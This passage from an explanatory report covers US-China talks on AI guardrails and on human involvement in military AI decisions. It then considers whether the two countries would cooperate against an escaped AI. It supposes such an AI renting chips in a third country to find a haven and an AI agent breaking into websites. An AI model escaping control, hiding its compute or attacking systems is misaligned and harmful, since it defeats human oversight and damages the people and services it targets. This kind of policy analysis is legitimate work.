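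On 20 November, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ reports he gave no details. The same day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA notes the military agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. It would apply to the two countries' own armed forces rather than to an AI that neither controlled.

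The next dialogue was due to take place on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a news report from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網. It isn't clear whether it took place.

Neither China nor the United States has announced a duty to help contain an escaped AI or refuse it shelter. The channel between them might not even be used to warn about a haven. According to VOA, Triolo thinks a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in one of the two countries. An AI quietly renting chips in a third country wouldn't fit that description until it attacked someone in China or the United States.
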